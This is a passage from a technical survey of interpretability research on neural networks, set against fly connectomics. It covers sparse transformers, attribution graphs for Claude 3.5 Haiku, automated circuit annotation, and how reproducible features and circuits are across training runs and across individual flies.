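The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters. It reads two numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. ARC showed that the network compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the larger of $a_0$ and $a_1$ always favours the right answer. In the other two, they need to be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. From this,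 ARC calculated the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000 without running it on any examples.

To decide whether this counts as full understanding, ARC adds up, in bits, the lucky facts about the parameters that the explanation relies on. A parameter's sign counts as one bit, because it could have been either positive or negative. A match to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation full if its total is no higher than the number of bits that training used to select the network, and thinks this explanation plausibly meets that standard.

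The same approach fails on a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Two of its 16 units together keep track of the largest number so far, and three others compare the latest number with the largest of various subsets. Most of the remaining 11 units have too many connections for ARC to separate them this way. ARC also built a network by hand from the same idea, with 22 units and 99% accuracy, but this only shows that the idea works, because most of the trained network's units don't correspond to units in the hand-built one. Olah and colleagues' hand-built curve detectors were better evidence because they replaced the original detectors within the same network, InceptionV1.

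The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Nanda and colleagues explained a network with about 226,000 parameters, while ARC can't explain one with 432, because the tasks and the standards of explanation differ. Modular addition has a neat mathematical solution that training happened to find, and Nanda and colleagues accepted small unexplained remainders. ARC can't ignore such remainders because it wants to calculate the network's accuracy from its parameters. ARC's networks also had no special training to make them readable, and only the smallest clearly meets the fourth sense of completeness.

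### Training a network to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead changed the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share it kept fell gradually from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit then had only a few connections, so the model had less opportunity to spread one concept over many units.

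The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single unit or one of the numbers a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation. They trained the switches to keep the loss on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible.

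At the same loss on the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar overall ability. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The simplest one closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections:

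1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second unit to the end of the string.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

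The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data. So Gao and colleagues explained what these components do in this task, but not everything they do.

Their circuit for nested lists predicted a mistake that nobody had noticed, which is stronger evidence than reproducing correct answers. The model closes a list with two square brackets instead of one if an "open bracket" signal, averaged over all the text so far, is high enough. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, even without any pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

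Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and traced them by hand, which took about a day per task. The sparse models therefore remain far from complete in the fourth sense, even though they were made to be readable.

### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning could find circuits for tasks the model doesn't perform. In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes followed this nonsensical rule more than 95% of the time. The sensible rule, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

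In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with a pronoun matching the first name. The sentences used for pruning always named one male and one female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they were almost always wrong on those sentences.

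The pruned walking circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found in the fly's nerve cord had a similar fault. It lost the full network's speed control because the program, as in the previous case, discarded whatever the test didn't measure.

These results are stronger evidence against the pruning than against the sparse training. Drori also set the deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have been much larger, with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Some of the most attractive circuits may therefore be small partly because they leave out parts the model uses.

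### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also test a sparse model by starting from its weights instead of a chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model write a short program that describes those places, such as "after a quotation mark".

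To check a description of a weight, they removed the weight and then put it back only where the description applied. The weight passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage and putting it back everywhere else repaired no more than 25%. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
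|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable description. Among the weights that matter most, about a quarter have one. Describing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it contributes. These figures are a fairer measure of completeness than a list of successful circuits, because the researchers sampled the weights at random and tested them on text representative of the model's whole training data.

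### The price of readability

Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produces smaller circuits and better predictions, because there are more possible places for the connections. But the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists both the amount of computation and this limit as unsolved.

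Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in stronger models. The bracket-counting mistake also occurs in ordinary models, but the team showed this only for models of similar ability.

The researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to perform similar computations layer by layer, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both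 models had only four layers, and the tests showed only that a single signal can carry over from the sparse model to the ordinary one, not that the two work in the same way.

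## Tracing circuits in large language models

Ordinary language models have dense weights, and training readable models to replace them entirely costs too much. Researchers at Anthropic instead train a readable substitute for part of an existing model, then trace how the substitute produces one answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows the features that were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the output.

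### How to build an attribution graph

The method replaces the transformer's MLP layers, the blocks of units that work on each token separately. It has six steps:

1. Train a transcoder. This is a sparse dictionary much like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one.
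2. Run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each of the others. Keep these fixed from now on, along with the factors by which the model rescales its vectors.
3. For every layer and token, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the MLP layer's true output, and add the difference back as an "error node". On this prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original, however much the transcoder missed.
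4. Calculate how much each node contributes directly to each later one. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features by hand, and combine those with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

Step 4 is simple because of step 2. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only operations between one feature and the next are addition and multiplication by constants, so the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

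$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all routes from source to target that don't pass through another feature. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if this sum exceeds a threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't trace what produced them.

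For the pruning, suppose that a graph has only three nodes: the token "Dallas", a feature for Texas and the output "Austin". "Dallas" contributes 4 to the Texas feature and 2 directly to the output. The Texas feature therefore has an activation of 4, and with a weight of 1.5 it contributes 6 to the output. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total input of the node it leads to. The output then gets 2/8 = 0.25 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.75 from the Texas feature, which gets all of its own input from "Dallas". With the receiving nodes as rows and the sending nodes as columns, in the order Dallas, Texas, Austin, this gives

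$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=A+A^2+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0.75&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In $B$, the total influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1 for "Dallas" and 0.75 for the Texas feature.

This is almost the same sum as the influence score for the fly's brain and nerve cord, and it also ignores signs. Unlike the fly score, it needs no scaling to stay finite, because influence passes only from earlier layers to later ones, never in loops. The bigger difference is that the fly score uses fixed synapse counts, while every edge from a feature in an attribution graph includes the feature's activation on one prompt.

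Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning program keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have identified the state and then its capital, or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excite features that promote the name of some capital. Both groups then excite features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to "Austin", so a shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step route.

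The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested the original. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and recorded what changed. Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

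They then built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, which predicts that specific answer, whereas a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain it.

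Ameisen and colleagues point out that their way of changing features almost forces the direct effects to match the graph, so the drop in Texas activity after inhibiting Dallas is only weak evidence that the graph is right. The effects further along, especially on the answer, are more informative. The team also often had to push features well below zero to change an answer. Setting them to zero should have been enough if the features captured the whole mechanism, so the team suspects that they capture only part of it.

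The two-step route appears across prompts and in more than one model. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 similar questions about US states and countries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Their program found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. The correct answer became less likely when they suppressed the group and more likely when they amplified it.

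### How much of a model the graphs cover

The table collects the main coverage figures. The figures for the first two models come from Anthropic. Those for Qwen3-8B, an open model, come from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which changed how a cross-layer transcoder chooses its active features.

| Measure | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
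| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million | 1.2 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 | 360 |
| MLP output not reconstructed | 11.5% | 21.7% | 27.1% |
| Substitute alone predicts the same next token | 50% of prompts | – | – |
| Completeness score | 0.80 (one prompt) | – | 0.90 (average of 100) |
| Replacement score | 0.61 (one prompt) | – | 0.62 (average of 100) |
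| Prompts with a satisfying account | – | about 25% | – |

For the 50% figure, Ameisen and colleagues ran the substitute without error nodes and let it calculate its own attention patterns. To exclude easy cases, they chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's mistakes build up from layer to layer, and on half of these prompts they changed the most likely next token. The substitute would probably do better on ordinary text.

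The two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through error nodes. Suppose that in the earlier example an error node supplies 40% of the Texas feature's input and "Dallas" supplies only 60%. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt without passing through an error node:

$$0.25 + 0.75\times 0.6 = 0.70$$

The completeness score instead averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, and weights each node by its influence on the output. The output node has a weight of 1 and no direct input from errors, so the score is

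$$\frac{1\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.6}{1+0.75} = 0.83$$

Completeness is therefore the score that errors reduce less. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.9 regardless of path length, but only 59% of the influence that travels five steps avoids error nodes, so a completeness score of 0.9 does not mean that researchers can explain 90% of what the model did.

Neither score measures whether the substitute could work in place of the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score as a measure of *reconstruction*, despite its name, and uses "replacement" only for how well the whole substitute, run by itself, matches the original model. By that definition, only the 50% figure in the table measures replacement.

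Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the substitute model responds to changes as the original does. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change to both models, the results were similar one layer later but diverged badly over many layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short routes than for long ones.

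Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their case studies are all successes, and they add that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One failure involved a disguised request, which is among the cases people most want to understand. The prompt asked for password-stealing software in scrambled letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

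An error node resembles a loose fragment in a fly map that sends signals to a traced neuron, because in both cases something unidentified acts on a known unit. But network researchers have the advantage that an error node shows how much is missing. When a fly neuron's twig is missing, the neuron's total leaves out the inputs on that twig.

Larger dictionaries reduce the errors slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained share from 27% would take about 76 times as many features, or 90 million for a model of modest size. They say the cost of training kept them from testing larger dictionaries.

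### Why a graph is not a wiring diagram

Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to those neuroscientists use to produce a "wiring diagram" of the brain. But an attribution graph describes a model's activity on one prompt, so it is closer to a record of how activity spread through a fly's nerve cord as the fly took a single step than to a wiring diagram, which stays the same whatever the animal is doing.

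Most of the graph changes with the prompt, because the edges depend on activations, and the fixed attention patterns and error nodes come from one run of the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the substitute behaves identically to the original only on the input researchers built it for. Joining many graphs wouldn't necessarily give a general map. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all of them.

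By default, a graph also shows only active features, but sometimes a model's behavior depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why the model confidently invented an answer, a researcher would need to know what suppressed the features that promote declining, and the graph omits this unless the researcher adds it.

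A cross-layer transcoder can also omit steps that the model takes. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves the model to complete the pair for Copenhagen, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read but hides a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seem to reinforce each other.

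A map that applied to every prompt would be closer to a connectome, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to make one. They calculated a "virtual weight" $V_{ij}$ between every pair of features from the direction that feature $i$ adds to the residual stream and the direction to which feature $j$ responds. These weights don't depend on the prompt. But because all features share the same residual stream, practically every feature connects to every later one. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no obvious relation to games. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which usually has no effect on what the model does.

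In a fly, by contrast, most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them at all. To get something similar, the team adjusted each weight for how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V'_{ij} = \frac{E[a_i a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $E$ is an average over a large sample of text. The adjusted list for the game feature made much more sense. But if feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from becoming active, $a_ia_j$ is always zero, so the formula deletes a connection that matters. Inhibition is central to the fly's leg circuits, and a connectome made this way would miss much of it. These weights also leave out every route through attention.

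The approach worked better when the team restricted it to features active on two-digit addition. Haiku has features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these connect to features for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the sum's approximate size, which combines with the last digit to determine the answer. The connections follow this pattern across all 10,000 sums, so this map doesn't depend on a particular prompt, but it covers only a very small part of the model.

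Dividing up the weights themselves would avoid some of these problems, because the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found are the same for every prompt. But they have done this only for a four-layer model, and there is still no general map of a large model.

### Adding attention to the graphs

Holding attention fixed leaves out the most interesting part of how the model reaches some answers. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The original kind of graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This edge shows that the model said "Sally" because the name was in the text, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another.

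Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer such questions. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score, and a higher score makes the later token draw more on the earlier one. If $x_q$ is the vector of the token that is drawing information and $x_k$ that of the token it might draw on, the score is

$$x_q^T W x_k \approx \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,(u_i^T W v_j)$$

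where $W$ is fixed for each head, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features with directions $u_i$ and $v_j$. The approximation leaves out constant terms and reconstruction errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so researchers look only at the largest.

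In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant attention heads respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. A feature on "Sally" marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team reversed this feature's effect on the attention scores in a small share of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

In another case, researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with yellow, but found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and others when it didn't, and the model used the difference to answer. Changing the colour features that these heads compare was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

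The extension required the team to use autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply even less beyond the prompt. The scores also don't directly explain the competition between tokens, in which a head may attend little to one token because another scored higher. In a multiple-choice question, the team found that the model attends to features marking the correct answer, but error nodes obscured how it identified that answer.

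Attention was still an active research problem in 2026. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, wrote that the field lacked tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed a way to find the relevant directions without a sparse dictionary. Anthropic released a viewer for individual attention heads, described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 that was trained further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of an average edge took 16 times fewer token pairs than in the ordinary version. As with other training for readability, however, the explanation applies to the modified model.

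Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than individual MLP neurons and gave better graphs. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Tracing neurons directly requires no separate dictionary, so there are no reconstruction errors to put in error nodes. The two results don't directly conflict, because a small circuit may still consist of units that are hard to interpret, and the comparisons used different dictionaries.

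Other teams have applied the method to models that process images and text and to models that generate images. Most work on text models outside Anthropic uses fairly small open models. Zhuo and colleagues hope to help make circuit tracing practical for the most capable models, which suggests they don't think it is practical yet.

### Handing the analysis to AI

According to Patel and colleagues, a person takes one to two hours to annotate a graph. They automated the annotation with a language model, GPT-5 mini. For each feature, the model reads five passages on which the feature is active and the words that the feature promotes, then writes a description. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, adds the rest in batches and merges groups that have the same meaning. Annotating a graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and annotating one of about 585 nodes costs 61 cents.

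On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were at least as coherent as the human ones in tests judged by a language model. But a coherent group isn't necessarily a step in the computation. The program ignores the graph's edges, which human annotators use, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses more of this information. It groups neurons by which words in the prompt activate them and which outputs they promote, then uses language models to describe each group and test the descriptions. On the state capitals task in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, these descriptions predicted what activated a group about as well as human-written ones did, and predicted the group's effects on the output better. The program also found groups of neurons through which a prompt made the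 model give harmful medical advice. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), AI agents do more of the research. Each agent studies one component of a circuit and describes its role, and a language model then groups the components. But a researcher first has to choose the task and supply the circuit.

State capitals are a convenient test because researchers know what to expect, but that also makes the test easier to pass. The Dallas example has been public since 2025, and a language model that sees the prompt can predict that there should be a group for Texas. Patel and colleagues' interventions partly guard against this, since intervening on a group with the right label but the wrong features would probably not change the answer.

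Their attempt to find something new is a harder test. They annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a stronger language model choose the ten most interesting, and found two of these worth presenting. In one, the model continued a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence didn't mention water, and the model then named a river, which suggests that it had planned ahead. Two out of 1,000 is a low yield, but there may have been more, since nobody looked at the other 990.

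### Comparing the labour with the fly

At the BANC proofreaders' rate, checking the 30 million features in the Haiku dictionary would take about 7,400 person-years. The 34-million-feature dictionary that Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 would take more than 8,000.

This comparison is useful for judging scale but misleading about the work people do. Fly proofreaders decide which pieces belong to the same cell. For a dictionary of features, training does the corresponding job. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a dictionary of five million features for a model with nine billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on a single high-end processor. People spend their time working out what the features mean. The human annotators of Patel and colleagues' 15 graphs grouped about 34 features in each. At one to two hours per graph, they would have spent two to four minutes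 on each feature. At that speed, 30 million features would take roughly 500 to 1,000 person-years.

Automation nearly removes this cost. At 61 cents for 585 features, describing all 30 million with GPT-5 mini would cost about $31,000. A laboratory could easily afford that, so the number of features is no longer the main obstacle to labelling them all.

The connections between features are harder to trace. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, nearly all with some weight, compared with 24 billion pairs in the BANC team's influence calculation. A computer can calculate the weights, but a person or program still has to decide which ones matter. Tracing circuits one prompt at a time avoids this problem, but the number of possible prompts is unlimited. BANC's 38.6 person-years would be enough to annotate 35,000 to 70,000 graphs by hand, and a popular model answers far more prompts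 than that every day.

Researchers also can't easily tell how often an automatic label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that some features for "6 plus 9" meant "sums ending in 5", and noticed the mistake only because they could check every possible sum. For most features, researchers can't check every case. Berg and colleagues could set a target error rate of 3% for AutoProof, their program for attaching loose fragments in the fly map, because a fragment either belongs to a neuron or it doesn't. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as an error in labeling a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

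## Whether different individuals and different analyses give the same circuit

Even without a known correct circuit to compare against, researchers can repeat their work and see whether they get the same result. Fly biologists can map another animal, and network researchers can train another network or analyse the same one with a different method. When the results disagree, the individuals may really differ, one of the analyses may be wrong, or the method may allow more than one answer.

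### The same neurons in different flies

In *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons*, Stürner, Brooks and colleagues traced every neuron that passes through the neck in MANC, FANC and a map of another female's brain. The male cord has 1,328 descending neurons and the female cord 1,347. The team matched cells by shape, position and connections, and found counterparts for 92% to 99% of them, depending on the group of neurons and on whether they compared two flies or the two sides of one fly.

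Between the male and female cords, 426 ascending and descending neurons had no match. The team thinks that about 60% of these differ because of sex, and that the rest, about 170 cells or less than 3% of those compared, reflect ordinary variation or errors in the reconstruction.

Researchers comparing the male and female nerve cords had only one of each, so they needed a way to tell sex differences from individual ones. They called a neuron potentially sex-specific if it was well reconstructed and had a partner on the other side of the same fly but no match in the other fly. This test excludes many individual differences, but not those that affect both sides of one fly. Biologists now have two mapped cords of each sex, so they can check these neurons again.

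Some neurons are hard to match even between the left and right sides of one fly. Those that release neuropeptides often have quite different shapes on the two sides. Others belong to groups of near-identical neurons whose number differs between the sides, so the team matched groups rather than individual neurons.

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that the BANC team linked 147,846 neurons to types biologists had already named, with a match rate of 93.1% for the central brain and nerve cord. This is slightly weaker evidence of repeatability than it looks, because the team mostly searched for the best match among existing types instead of sorting the cells from scratch. That kind of search could mislabel an unusual neuron.

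### How much the connections vary

Stürner and colleagues compared connections in most detail for DNa02, the descending neuron that turns a walking fly. Nearly all of its strong partners were the same types in both sexes, but a connection in the female typically had less than half as many synapses as the same connection in the male (a line fitted to the counts had a slope of 0.42).

Most of this difference is probably technical. DNa02 has 23,836 recorded output synapses in FANC and 40,418 in MANC, a ratio of 0.59, which is close to the ratio of 0.60 for all synapses in the two maps (45 million to 75 million). The two sides of the female cord also differed from each other nearly as much as the two flies did, with a slope of 0.45. Comparing each connection's share of the receiving cell's input instead of its raw count raised the slope between the flies to 0.69. The correlation between the flies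 was 0.77 or 0.53, depending on the measure, while the correlation between the two sides of the male cord was 0.93.

The maps agree well on which cell types connect strongly, but not on how strong those connections are. Among the leg-control interneurons, all 67 types that stay within one leg's region were matched between the maps, as were 72 of the 75 types that link different legs. So when simulations of the male and female maps end with slightly different minimal walking circuits, the reason is probably not that one fly lacks the cells.

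Some circuits differ between individuals. DNp13 is recognisably the same type of neuron in both sexes, but only one of its strong partners in the nerve cord is the same. In females, it connects to motor neurons of the abdomen, and activating it pushes out the egg-laying organ, apparently to reject a male. In males, it connects strongly to a neuron involved in courtship song. A biologist who mapped this circuit in one sex and assumed it was the same in the other would be wrong.

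### Features from different random starts

Researchers can repeat the analysis of a neural network on the same individual. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both dictionaries had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

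They paired the features one to one to maximize the average overlap between partners. They did this once with the directions the encoder uses to detect features and once with the directions the decoder uses to rebuild activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with an overlap of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

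The closest fly equivalent would be two teams tracing the same images of the same animal and agreeing on fewer than half of the cells. Training more dictionaries increased the overlap only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a researcher who trains one dictionary will miss features that another dictionary would have found.

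Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more hopeful account of this disagreement. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the dictionary limits the number of active features:

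| How the dictionary limits activity | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Fixed number of active features | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| Fixed number of active features | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 90% | 4% | 60% |

The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, although the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for their rarity.

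The unstable features rarely reappeared individually across runs, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space each time. This could happen if the network stores several features in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, and each dictionary describes that space with different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this explanation could work by planting 100 features in 32-dimensional artificial data. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but the team doesn't claim that it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

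Stability is a useful check because readable labels aren't enough. In dictionaries trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Stable features can also be wrong. Feature absorption lowers the training loss, so the same error may appear in every run. The penalty on total activity gives the most repeatable dictionaries in the table, but it is also the kind that encourages absorption.

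### Different networks, different methods

Two networks trained on the same task are closer to two flies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers on modular addition, with remainders after division by 59. Some learned the method that Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong's team calls the Clock method. Others learned the Pizza method, the one based on the midpoint of the two positions that Yip and colleagues later examined. The Pizza method gives a possible answer $c$ the score

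$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Clock score is the same without the first factor, which becomes small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one network, the best single circle gave 33% accuracy and three together gave 91%.

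Zhong and colleagues could tell which method a network used from its outputs. For each circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They could also influence which method a network learned by changing its design. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock method, while those forced to attend equally to both numbers tended to learn the Pizza method.

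By a strict standard, only 34% of their one-layer networks and about 6% to 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later work. A researcher who had analysed one network correctly could therefore have been wrong about most of the others, even though they all solved the same problem.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza methods are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one of the Pizza networks, some units respond to roughly every fourth number, and groups of units with other spacings narrow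 the answer further. The Clock networks have similar groups.

Both descriptions can be right, because the networks share a general strategy but implement it differently, just as two flies can share a cell type without having the same synapses. But a researcher who wants to change a particular weight, or predict which inputs a network will get wrong, needs the more detailed description.

Individual flies probably match each other better than separately trained networks do, because flies' neurons develop from the same families of cells under similar genetic instructions, while a network starts from random weights. Differences between networks matter a lot if researchers hope to reuse an explanation for the next model, but less if they only want to explain one particular model, since they can study the exact copy that people use.

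### Three tests for a circuit

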